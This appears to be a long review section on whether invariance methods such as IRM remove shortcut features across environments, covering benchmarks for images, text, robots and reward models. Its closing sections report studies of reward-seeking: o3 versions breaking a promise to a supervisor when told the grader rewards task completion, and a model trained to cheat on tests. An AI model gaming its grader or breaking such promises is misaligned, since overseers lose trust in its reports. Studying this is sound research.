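Even with enough data from sufficiently different environments, finding the core features may take too long. Gu and colleagues study the problem of deciding, from the exact covariances of all the variables in two environments, whether any non-empty set of variables has best linear coefficients that are nonzero and the same in both. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for every case would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast algorithm is known. It remains NP-hard even when the data fully determine the right answer.

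Zhou and colleagues prove a related result for typical rather than worst-case instances of a constructed problem. They hide a core feature as a combination of a few variables among many, and add one shortcut whose relation to the label differs between environments. Two environments are enough, γ can be large, and an exhaustive search finds the core feature from a moderate number of examples. But any fast algorithm that succeeded with that many examples could also find hidden sparse patterns, a problem they assume is hard.

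The result depends on that assumption, which they motivate with well-known hard problems but do not derive from them. In this construction, the core feature would be hard to find even without the shortcut. The theorem therefore shows that diverse environments do not guarantee an efficient solution, but not that shortcuts are the obstacle.

In synthetic tests designed to contain many misleading candidates, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy. Exhaustive search is practical for choosing 4 features out of 20, which can be done in only 4,845 ways, but not for the thousands of features in a deep network.

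Neither result rules out fast methods for easier problems. Zhou and colleagues note that checking one feature at a time is enough if the shortcuts' correlations with the label clearly vary across environments and the core features' correlations do not. Gu and colleagues propose a method that penalizes each variable according to how much predictions change across environments when a model includes it. The amount of computation depends on how large a set of variables the method checks at once, and small sets suffice when the problem's structure is simple enough.

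### Choosing environments to collect

These results favour building a dataset from a few dissimilar sources rather than many similar ones. Suppose there is one shortcut, and a developer can collect from either ten sources where its coefficient lies between 0.8 and 0.9 or two where it is 0.5 and 0.9. The second option has a γ of 0.4 instead of 0.1, so by the formula above it needs a sixteenth as many examples in total. Adding more sources between 0.8 and 0.9 would not remove this difference. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise developers whose estimate of γ is low to look for more diverse environments before collecting more examples from similar ones.

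With several shortcuts, the sources must also differ in several respects. A country with sandy pastures helps reveal that the ground is a shortcut, but its skies may be the same as elsewhere. Adding nine more countries with unusual ground but the same skies would not reveal that the sky is a shortcut too. The thresholds for IRM still apply, so even with two very different countries, some combination of ground and sky may appear to have the same relationship to the label in both. A third country is most useful if that relationship changes there.

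## Whether hospitals, cameras and other image sources are different enough

The theorems give conditions under which environments expose a shortcut, but not how often real image sources meet those conditions. Sceptics of invariance methods argue from experiments that these sources seldom do. When researchers train on images from several real sources and tune every method with equal care, pooled training does about as well as the invariance methods, or better. If knowing which hospital or camera produced an image gave much usable information about shortcuts, methods that use this information should clearly outperform pooled training in some of these comparisons.

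### The record of pooled training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets with several environments each. In the PACS dataset, the environments are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. In Terra Incognita, they are four camera-trap locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all the environments but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every environment. They tried 20 random settings for each of nine algorithms and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

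They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings. The table gives OOD accuracy averaged over the seven datasets. CORAL matches the means and covariances of features across environments.

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Pooled training | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Each training environment, left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 63.9% |
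| Images from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.1% |

No algorithm beat the pooled average by more than one point under any rule, but the choice of rule changed the score of pooled training by five points. Most of the drop in the second row comes from Colored MNIST, which has only two training environments. Leaving one out means training on a single environment, so an invariance method has no other environment to compare it with.

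The third rule, which needs labelled images from the test environment, gives IRM a small lead over pooled training, but only because of Colored MNIST, where IRM scores 70.2% and pooled training 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averages almost two points less. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

Their pooled networks also outperformed earlier published results, scoring 85.7% on PACS, for example, against a previous best of 84.5%. They credit a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, including random colour changes. They describe augmentation as a way to remove features, so their baseline already had some hand-chosen invariances. Sceptics can cite this as support, since a few generic image edits need no environment labels.

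In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested the methods on data closer to practical use. One of their ten datasets has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps. Another has 455,954 patches of tissue slides from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. The camera-trap dataset is scored by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

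| | Pooled training, familiar sources | Pooled training, new sources | CORAL, new sources | IRM, new sources | Group DRO, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps (macro F1) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tissue slides (accuracy) | 93.2% | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |

Results on the slides varied by six to eight points between training runs, so the ranking of the methods there is uncertain. On the cameras, IRM and Group DRO trailed by much more than the results varied between runs. The researchers chose the settings on a separate set of cameras that appeared in neither the training nor the test data, so the poor results don't come from tuning on familiar cameras. With 323 cameras, a shortage of environments is also unlikely to explain them. The methods had plenty of room to improve accuracy, because Koh and colleagues had picked datasets where it dropped sharply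 on new sources.

#### Newer comparisons

Both benchmarks date from 2020, but recent results are similar. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports averages over four DomainBed datasets with a ResNet-50 network: 59.8% for pooled training, 58.1% for CORAL and 52.2% for IRM. Two newer methods, Fishr (60.8%) and SAGM (61.9%), did better than pooled training. Pooled training also reached 61.9% with a small vision transformer, so changing the network helped as much as switching to SAGM.

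Differences between laboratories can exceed differences between methods. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists earlier benchmark scores on Terra Incognita of 46.1% for pooled training and 47.6% for CORAL. The paper's own runs gave 49.0% for pooled training and 41.6% for CORAL. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, its runs gave 67.1% and 67.3%.

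*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its causal method beat pooled training by two to four points on three DomainBed datasets when the researchers froze the pretrained network and trained only what came after it. When they trained the whole network on PACS, with photographs as the test environment, the causal method scored 95.0%, pooled training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. This is only one test environment, and an easy one, but it suggests that ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network can provide the same benefit as the causal method.

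*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) interprets DomainBed as evidence that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* warns that web-scale pretraining sets are so varied that they may include the style of the test environment. For example, a model pretrained on many cartoons is not generalizing to a new environment when it classifies a cartoon.

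### New backgrounds and changed correlations

Defenders of invariance methods reply that most of these datasets test something other than shortcut removal. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves observed that the environment changes the look of the images in all their datasets, but probably changes the relation between image and label only in Colored MNIST. A network that uses no shortcut can still misclassify slides that a hospital has stained an unfamiliar shade of pink, and a penalty on unstable correlations does not train it to handle the new stain.

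*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) turns this distinction into two measurements. Let *p* be the training distribution, *q* the test distribution, and *z* a value of the features that do not determine the label.

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*)| d*z*, over values that occur in only one distribution
correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(*p*(*z*)*q*(*z*)) Σ_y |*p*(*y* | *z*) − *q*(*y* | *z*)| d*z*, over values that occur in both

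Diversity shift measures how many feature values are new, whereas environment diversity concerns the relation between shortcut and label. Suppose half the training photographs show pasture and half show desert, and the terrain matches the animal 90% of the time. If the test photographs show the same terrains in the same proportions, but the terrain matches the animal only 10% of the time, the correlation shift is 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0. If every test photograph shows snow instead, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0.

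Ye and colleagues estimate both quantities on real images by training a network to identify the environment of each labelled image, then applying the formulas to the features it learns. The table combines their estimates with the test accuracy of four methods. NICO contains photographs of animals and vehicles against different backgrounds.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Pooled training | IRM | V-REx | Group DRO |
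|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 81.5% | 81.1% | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 | 63.3% | 63.0% | 63.5% | 63.2% |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 40.7% | 36.8% |
| Tissue slides | 1.07 | 0.00 | 94.7% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 95.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 | 29.9% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Celebrity photographs | 0.02 | 0.29 | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
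| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 | 72.1% | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.0% |

On the four datasets with no measured correlation shift, none of the three other methods beat pooled training by more than half a point. On Colored MNIST, IRM was twice as accurate as pooled training, though Ye and colleagues chose the settings using the test environment. These results fit the reply, but the last two rows do not, because both datasets have a substantial correlation shift and no method clearly beat pooled training on either.

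A possible reason is that the two training environments in each of those datasets, which Ye and colleagues built, differ very little. In NICO, the background matches the class in 97.6% of images in one training environment and 95.1% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. In the celebrity photographs, gender matches hair colour in 96.2% and 92.4% of the training images and 50% of the test images. The relation changes much more at test time, but an invariance method can use only the difference between the training environments. In Colored MNIST, that difference is ten percentage points. If the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, as in the theory of Zhou and colleagues, NICO would need about 17 times as many images as a dataset with a ten-point difference. Its two training environments have 3,280 images in total.

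The correlation shift of zero measured for Terra Incognita may only mean that there was almost nothing to compare. The formula counts only feature values that occur on both sides, and the camera locations share few of them. The zero therefore does not show that backgrounds relate to species in the same way everywhere. The estimates are also rough. The diversity shift for the tissue slides, 1.07 with an error of 0.80, is above the theoretical maximum of 1. Zhou and colleagues also attribute the weak results on DomainBed to its shifts, which tend to be subtle and spread over many dimensions, while the shortcuts in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds are simple and change strongly.

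Sceptics can accept this reply and still be right about practice. These hospitals and cameras are real sources of the kind developers have, and if the sources don't reveal the shortcut, environment labels will not help. But a null result is evidence about the sources tested, so it doesn't show that IRM will also fail for a developer whose sources differ in a way that reveals the shortcut.

### Tests that reward the shortcut

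*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check the benchmarks. On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on new data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". A benchmark where shortcuts do harm should not show this pattern strongly.

In Colored MNIST, predicting the label from colour is more accurate than predicting it from shape during training, but less accurate at test time. If colour matched the label as often at test time as in training, models that used colour as a shortcut would also get higher test scores than models that used shape.

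Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift can reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the strong positive correlation disappears under these conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still have the correlation, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for judging methods that remove shortcuts. For new benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can change real data in ways that are hard for researchers to arrange.

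Another common interpretation of the same pattern, which favours the sceptics, is that harmful shortcuts may be rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averages hide them. Their procedure, OODSelect, searches a test set for images on which models do worse the more accurate they are on familiar data. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test images.

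In chest X-rays, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and central part of the chest). A search for subsets with this reversed pattern can also find some by chance, so a subset that matches a medical condition is better evidence than a large one with no clear theme. These results weaken the claim that shortcuts are harmless on the standard benchmarks. They do not show that environment labels would have prevented the failures, but the researchers have released subsets for DomainBed and WILDS that others could use to test this.

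### A shortcut equally strong in every hospital

An invented example shows what environment labels can contribute in different situations. A developer has X-rays from two hospitals and wants to detect pneumonia. The core feature is a cloudy patch in the lungs. The shortcut is the type of scanner, because staff take a portable machine to the beds of the sickest patients. Half the patients in every hospital have pneumonia. The table gives the share of images in which each feature agrees with the diagnosis.

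| | Hospital A | Hospital B | New hospital with the same habits | New hospital with only portable scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patch | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Scanner type | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Scanner type predicts illness equally well in all the training hospitals, as terrain can predict the label equally well in both countries. IRM therefore treats it as invariant and keeps it, as pooled training does. In a new hospital with the same habits, both models do well, and a model that looks only at the lungs scores ten points lower. In a hospital with only portable scanners, both models call every patient sick and are right half the time. Neither test would show a difference between IRM and pooled training, even if IRM could do better with better data.

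### A shortcut whose strength varies

Now suppose that hospital A uses the portable scanner almost only for pneumonia patients, while B also uses it for many others.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | A and B pooled | New hospital with only portable scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patch | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Scanner type | 95% | 75% | 85% | 50% |

A model trained on the pooled data still relies on the scanner, which predicts the correct label 85% of the time in that data. IRM can train a model to ignore the scanner, as it does with colour in Colored MNIST, and use the patch instead. This raises accuracy from 50% to 80% in the hospital that has only portable scanners.

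This gain depends on where the developer deploys the model. In a new hospital that resembles A, the model that relies on the scanner would be right 95% of the time and the one that relies on the patch 80%. If a benchmark tested models in such a hospital, IRM would score 15 points lower because it had removed the shortcut.

The example also relies on overlap between the hospitals, which both use each type of scanner on some sick and some healthy patients. Camera traps often lack this overlap because each camera has its own background. A method can't check whether a particular rock predicts foxes equally well at two sites if the rock is at only one of them.

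### One class from each source

Overlap disappears when each class comes from a different source, as in the tuberculosis task of Bassi and colleagues. They report that the most popular open collections of COVID-19 X-rays contained few or no patients without the disease. Most researchers therefore took images of healthy patients, or those with other kinds of pneumonia, from databases from other hospitals and cities. The next table simplifies this to two sources of 1,000 images each, with a letter printed on every image from the first.

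| | Source 1, COVID-19 patients only | Source 2, healthy people only |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a cloudy patch | 800 | 200 |
| Share of these with COVID-19 | 100% | 0% |
| Images without a cloudy patch | 200 | 800 |
| Share of these with COVID-19 | 100% | 0% |
| Images with the printed letter | 1,000 | 0 |
| Share of these with COVID-19 | 100% | no images |
| Images without the printed letter | 0 | 1,000 |
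| Share of these with COVID-19 | no images | 0% |

As in the tuberculosis task, only a feature that identifies the source can pass the test for invariance, so exact IRM would discard the patch and keep the letter.

The other methods also favour the letter, for the simpler reason that it predicts the training labels perfectly. In this symmetrical example, IRMv1 does not penalize the patch, because it checks only the overall scale of the output, but it does not penalize the letter either. V-REx and Group DRO favour the letter because its error is zero in both sources. The environment label adds no information here because it is the same as the class label.

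Real collections contain such marks. Bassi and colleagues cite a study that accurately identified an X-ray's source database even after removing the lungs from the image, and another that found COVID-19 detectors were much less accurate on external data. A review found that many tuberculosis studies also mix datasets in this way. Lung masks like those for ISNet can exclude such marks, but environment labels would help only if the developer had some healthy patients from source 1 or some COVID-19 patients from source 2.

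### Shortcuts created by merging datasets

In the COVID-19 example, merging the sources creates the shortcut. Within source 1 the letter predicts nothing, because every image has it. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same mechanism in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot demonstrations that combines many independently collected sub-datasets. Three models trained on the collection were instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently went to pick up a can of cola, a task found only in another sub-dataset.

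Their theory separates factors that matter for the task, such as the position of an object, from factors that do not, such as the camera's viewpoint. It assumes that the two are independent within each sub-dataset. If two sub-datasets of equal size share no positions and no viewpoints, the normalized mutual information between position and viewpoint in the merged data is

4 / (*C* + 4)

where *C* is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of position and viewpoint in each sub-dataset. The measure is 0 if the two factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. With one position and one viewpoint per sub-dataset, *C* is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common positions and four equally common viewpoints in each, *C* is 8 and the result is ⅓. The viewpoint still reveals which sub-dataset a demonstration came from, but this leaves more of the position undetermined.

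Overlap between the sub-datasets weakens the connection further, but the shared values must also be about equally common in both. Suppose position 1 and viewpoint 1 each occur in 90% of the demonstrations in one sub-dataset and 10% in the other, with position 2 and viewpoint 2 making up the rest. Position and viewpoint are independent within each sub-dataset, but in the merged data, 82% of demonstrations pair position 1 with viewpoint 1 or position 2 with viewpoint 2.

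Xing and colleagues tested the idea on a real robot arm with the pretrained model π0. One sub-dataset showed one object, with its instruction, from one viewpoint, and the other showed a different object from a second viewpoint. After training on both, the robot succeeded in 20% of attempts when the viewpoints were swapped, and it often performed the task it had learned from the viewpoint it was given. The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both viewpoints. Success rose to 75% and the shortcut behaviour disappeared, even though the new demonstrations didn't show either original object from the other viewpoint.

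Adding variety carelessly can strengthen shortcuts. In one simulation, researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. One model's success rate on new combinations of tasks and viewpoints fell to zero because each viewpoint now identified a single task. Counting the viewpoints, or sources, would not have revealed this problem.

Xing and colleagues advise keeping irrelevant factors as similar as possible across sub-datasets, which seems to conflict with invariance methods, since these need sources that differ. The advice suits models trained on the merged data, which can learn a shortcut when sources differ in both task and background. They did not test training objectives that use the names of the sub-datasets. Such an objective could benefit if the sub-datasets contained the same viewpoints and tasks in different proportions, as with the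 two hospitals that used both scanners to different degrees. If the sub-datasets share no viewpoints, it has the same problem as with the printed letter.

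## Whether the assumption holds for text, reward models and agents

Text also comes from sources that could serve as environments, such as genres, websites and years. But IRM has done better on text when researchers built the environments themselves by controlling how often a known shortcut occurs with the label. Grunenwald and colleagues draw this contrast from earlier work. They report that Koh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for IRM on the natural sources in WILDS, some of which are text. They also report that Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (2021), found little benefit when the genres of a language dataset served as environments. IRM did better in Dranker, He and Belinkov's tests with built environments, but the gains were still small on real sentences.

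### Small gains on real sentences

Dranker and colleagues studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In the standard datasets, negation words in the hypothesis often accompany contradictions, so a model can guess the label without reading the premise.

The first experiment used artificial data in which the premise and hypothesis were single letters and an extra letter served as the shortcut. When the extra letter always pointed to the wrong label, pooled training scored 0% and IRM 100%. The second used about 549,000 real sentence pairs, with one of three tags before each hypothesis. The tag matched the label in 70% of pairs in one environment and 90% in the other. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model, as the tags become less reliable at test time.

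| Training | Tag matches 80% of test labels | Tag matches 33% | Tag matches none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tags | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Pooled, with tags | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRM, with tags | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

In the last column, IRM closes a little under half of the gap between pooled training with tags and training without them, compared with almost nine-tenths of the corresponding gap on Colored MNIST. The sentences here predict the label about 90% of the time, while the tags predict it only 80% of the time, so pooled training had less to gain from relying on the tags than on the colours in Colored MNIST.

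Nobody can reassign a real shortcut like negation at will, so Dranker and colleagues built the environments by selecting pairs. They trained a second model on the hypothesis alone and sorted the pairs by its output. Pairs it got confidently right follow the shortcut, and pairs it got confidently wrong go against it. They mixed these so that 70% followed the shortcut in one environment and 90% in the other. IRM raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1% on test pairs that go against the shortcut, but lowered it from 97.4% to 91.4% on pairs that follow it. For another shortcut, word overlap between the two sentences, the gain was 1.5 points, less than the variation between training runs. On two outside benchmarks designed to catch such shortcuts, IRM did no better than pooled training.

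Selection may have hurt IRM's performance by making the labels noisier in one environment than in the other. Annotators agreed less often on the pairs that go against the shortcut, so the environment with more of these pairs probably has noisier labels as well as a weaker shortcut. Even a correct reading of both sentences would then not predict the label equally well in the two environments.

Dranker and colleagues also varied the strength of the shortcut, the number of training examples and the share of examples that contain the shortcut. IRM lost its advantage when any of the three was low. Earlier studies had not covered the share of affected examples, but it matters because a difference between environments is hard to detect if few examples show it. With less data, some IRM runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy even on the training set, so a developer could notice and discard them without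 data from a new distribution.

### Three ways for a shortcut to arise

Grunenwald and colleagues asked whether IRM's success depends on how the shortcut arises. They used three collections of 87,000 to 128,000 texts: book reviews to classify as helpful or unhelpful, news articles to sort into four topics, and film descriptions to classify as thriller or romance. They created three kinds of shortcut in each collection.

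- **Label-generated.** The label determines the shortcut, as in Colored MNIST. The researchers inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before every common function word in the text. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- **Confounding.** A hidden factor influences both the label and the shortcut. The researchers drew a hidden class for some of the texts, sometimes overwrote the label with it, and inserted a word that revealed the hidden class with 1% or 10% errors.
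- **Selection bias.** The shortcut is a real property of the text, but the way people select the texts ties it to the label. The researchers kept mostly long romances and short thrillers, for example, with 70% of texts fitting this pattern in one environment and 90% in the other.

At test time they reversed the shortcut. All the models used the same frozen encoder, DistilBERT, which turns a text into 768 numbers. Pooled training and IRM (IRMv1, with the gradient penalty) each trained only one linear layer on top, so any difference in accuracy comes from the training objective. The table shows OOD accuracy.

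| Shortcut | Book reviews: pooled | Book reviews: IRM | News: pooled | News: IRM | Films: pooled | Films: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% | 67.2% | 41.7% | 79.8% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% | 63.8% | 24.4% | 69.9% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% | 72.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but it did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data where the shortcut still held.

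The results for confounding are the least reliable. An appendix compares four values of the penalty weight λ at four rates of label noise, and pooled training has higher OOD accuracy than IRM in every confounding setting. On news articles with 20% label noise, pooled training scores 81.4% and IRM scores 77.0% with the usual λ. But Grunenwald and colleagues write that IRM was consistently better and do not explain the discrepancy. They also chose λ by OOD accuracy, which a developer could not do. The choice of λ mattered little for the label-generated shortcuts. On book reviews with 20% label noise, IRM scored between 63.5% and 67.8% for all four values, while pooled training scored 11.2%.

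Label noise accounts for much of the size of these gains. The researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in the label-generated settings, so the text's real content predicted the labels less reliably than the inserted word did. In the appendix, with no noise, pooled training beat IRM on news articles by 80.7% to 73.3%. With 25% noise, pooled training fell to 30.9% while IRM reached 80.5%. On the other two collections, IRM led even without noise, but by less than it did with noise. Dranker and colleagues added no noise to their sentence pairs, which may be one reason IRM gained so much less there. Another may be that they trained all of BERT, which can use a shortcut in many more ways than a linear layer can.

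#### How large a difference is enough

Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the gap in the shortcut's strength between the two environments while keeping its average strength the same. With a gap of 20 points, for example, the shortcut matched the label in 75% of texts in one environment and 95% in the other. IRM often began to discard the shortcut even when the gap was small, and out-of-distribution accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

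They see this as encouraging for real sources, which may differ only slightly. But their linear layer had few weights and was trained on tens of thousands of texts. In the theory of Zhou and colleagues, the number of examples needed grows as the difference γ shrinks, so small gaps should be enough under such conditions. There is less reason to expect them to be enough for a large network trained on a few thousand examples.

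#### When the mix of labels changes

All three collections had the same proportions of each class in every environment. Grunenwald and colleagues explain why this matters when the label shapes the text, as a film's genre shapes its description. Suppose some phrasing is three times as common in descriptions of romances as in those of thrillers. In a source with equal numbers of both, a description with that phrasing has a 75% chance of describing a romance. In a source with four thrillers for every romance, the chance is 43%. Romances are described the same way in both sources, but the best prediction from the same words differs, so IRM's constraint can reject a core feature. Class proportions may differ between websites or genres, so a developer who uses these as environments may have to rebalance the classes first.

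A hidden factor causes a similar difficulty if its influence on the label varies between environments, because there is then no stable relationship for IRM to find. In the confounding experiments, that influence was the same in both environments, and the only difference was how reliably the inserted word indicated the hidden factor.

### Gender in biographies and actors in film reviews

Inserted words are an artificial shortcut, so Grunenwald and colleagues used 397,000 short biographies in which gender correlates with profession. They made ten tasks, each pairing a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, such as physician and nurse. The model did not receive gender as a separate input but could infer it from names and pronouns. The share of people with the typical gender for their profession was 99% in one training environment, 80% in the other, and zero in the test data.

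IRM raised average out-of-distribution accuracy from 43.35% with pooled training to 78.78%, and accuracy improved on every pair of professions. For the five pairs with the most similar biographies, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3%, and for the five least similar, from 58.4% to 85.3%. Pooled training relied more on gender when the professions were hard to tell apart by other means. Accuracy on the hardest pair, attorney and paralegal, rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below the 50% expected by chance.

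The link between gender and profession occurs naturally in these biographies, but the researchers created the environments by resampling the biographies to set the two percentages. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels because the vocabulary of each profession would otherwise have predicted it too well. Resampling required a gender label for every biography. A developer with such labels could use Group DRO, or choose training examples so that gender does not predict profession, but the study does not compare IRM with either. The study does not show that naturally occurring environments would be sufficient, because all of its environments came from inserting words or selecting texts. Grunenwald and colleagues leave that question to future work.

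The shortcut in their last test was an actor's name, which already has meaning for a language model. In 5% of a set of film reviews, they replaced the name of an actor with another, using Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. The new name matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other.

| Name in the test review | Pooled training | IRM, λ = 100 |
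|---|---|---|
| No name inserted | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name matches the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All three combined | 73.9% | 70.4% |

The strong penalty made accuracy depend much less on the name but lowered overall accuracy. With λ = 10, overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly higher than with pooled training, but a misleading name still reduced accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 18.6 for pooled training.

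A test that reports only average accuracy would also miss the difference between negative and positive reviews. At λ = 100, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on average, but accuracy fell 14.8 points on negative reviews and rose 5.1 on positive ones. In positive reviews, the model still used the name, but it had begun to treat Adam Sandler as a sign of praise. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the encoder may have linked the two names to sentiment with different strengths during pretraining, so one penalty weight could not suit both.

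### Environments for reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, so it is a classifier and can learn shortcuts like any other. In an invented case, a developer wants the score to reflect correctness, and two groups of raters supply the preferences. The more correct answer wins 75% of the time in both groups. The longer answer wins 90% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second. Training on the pooled data favours length, which predicts the preferred answer 80% of the time overall. An invariance method that uses the raters' group as the environment label could detect that the relationship between length and preference differs between the groups.

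Preference data avoid the differences in class proportions found between film genres. If the developer shuffles the two answers in each pair, raters in every group will prefer the first one about half the time. But preference data add another problem, because the label is a matter of opinion. Raters who read on a phone, for example, may really want shorter answers. Length then relates to preference differently in each group, and a method that discards length for that reason ignores part of what people asked for. A developer cannot tell from the environment labels whether a difference between raters is a bias or a legitimate preference.

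### A cue present in every task

Reinforcement learning has a language model attempt many tasks and makes behaviour that scores well more likely. A trained reward model can grade some of these tasks, while others may be graded by a program that runs tests on the language model's code. Developers call each kind of task an environment, and varied tasks expose many shortcuts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, as their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains. Levels with the coin elsewhere would separate the two behaviours.

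The grader is a harder case because it is present in every task. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards rather than on what the developer intends. The invented figures below show how often each strategy would earn full reward if the grader made mistakes in 2%, 5% and 15% of tasks and the model could predict those mistakes.

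| Strategy | Coding | Mathematics | Written reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the developer intends | 98% | 95% | 85% |
| Do what the grader rewards | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The grader's preference predicts reward equally well in every task, so it is an invariant feature. The developer's intention predicts reward better in some tasks than in others, so a method that discards unstable relations would wrongly discard it. Correcting the grader's mistakes would remove the incentive to depart from the developer's intention, but a model that followed either the preference or the intention would then earn full reward in every task, and training would not select one over the other. Højmark and colleagues conclude that adding more varied training tasks, the usual remedy for a shortcut, may fail here.

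Variety may even make matters worse. The post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and illustrates this with a toy mathematical model. In the model, even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, it dominates by the end of training when the tasks are diverse enough. The reason may be that a habit suited to one kind of task earns little reward on the others, while attention to the grader helps on all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to test arguments of this kind, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

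#### Separating the grader from the developer

Since ordinary tasks do not separate the two strategies, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite information about their grader. They trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour.

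The design depends on giving the leadership the opposite preference. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference and models inferred that the others shared it, so a change in behaviour could have been an attempt to please any of them. To check the final design, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the user, the grader and the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please.

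They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
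| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. On harmless matters of coding style, the later versions also chose the grader's preferred style more often on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Their choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. Redwood Research had deliberately trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat by exploiting its tests. That version shifted by 86 points towards the grader's preferred style, compared with 33 for the original.

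These results concern unreleased versions of one model, mostly on coding tasks. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it casts little doubt on the o3 results, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always increase reward-seeking.

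The invented documents supply the contrast that the training tasks lack, as a reversed shortcut does in an image test, but they only measure the problem and don't remove it. A developer cannot simply train on tasks where the grader and the developer disagree, because the grader still assigns the reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that penalizing a bad action may only teach the model that this action scores badly in that setting.

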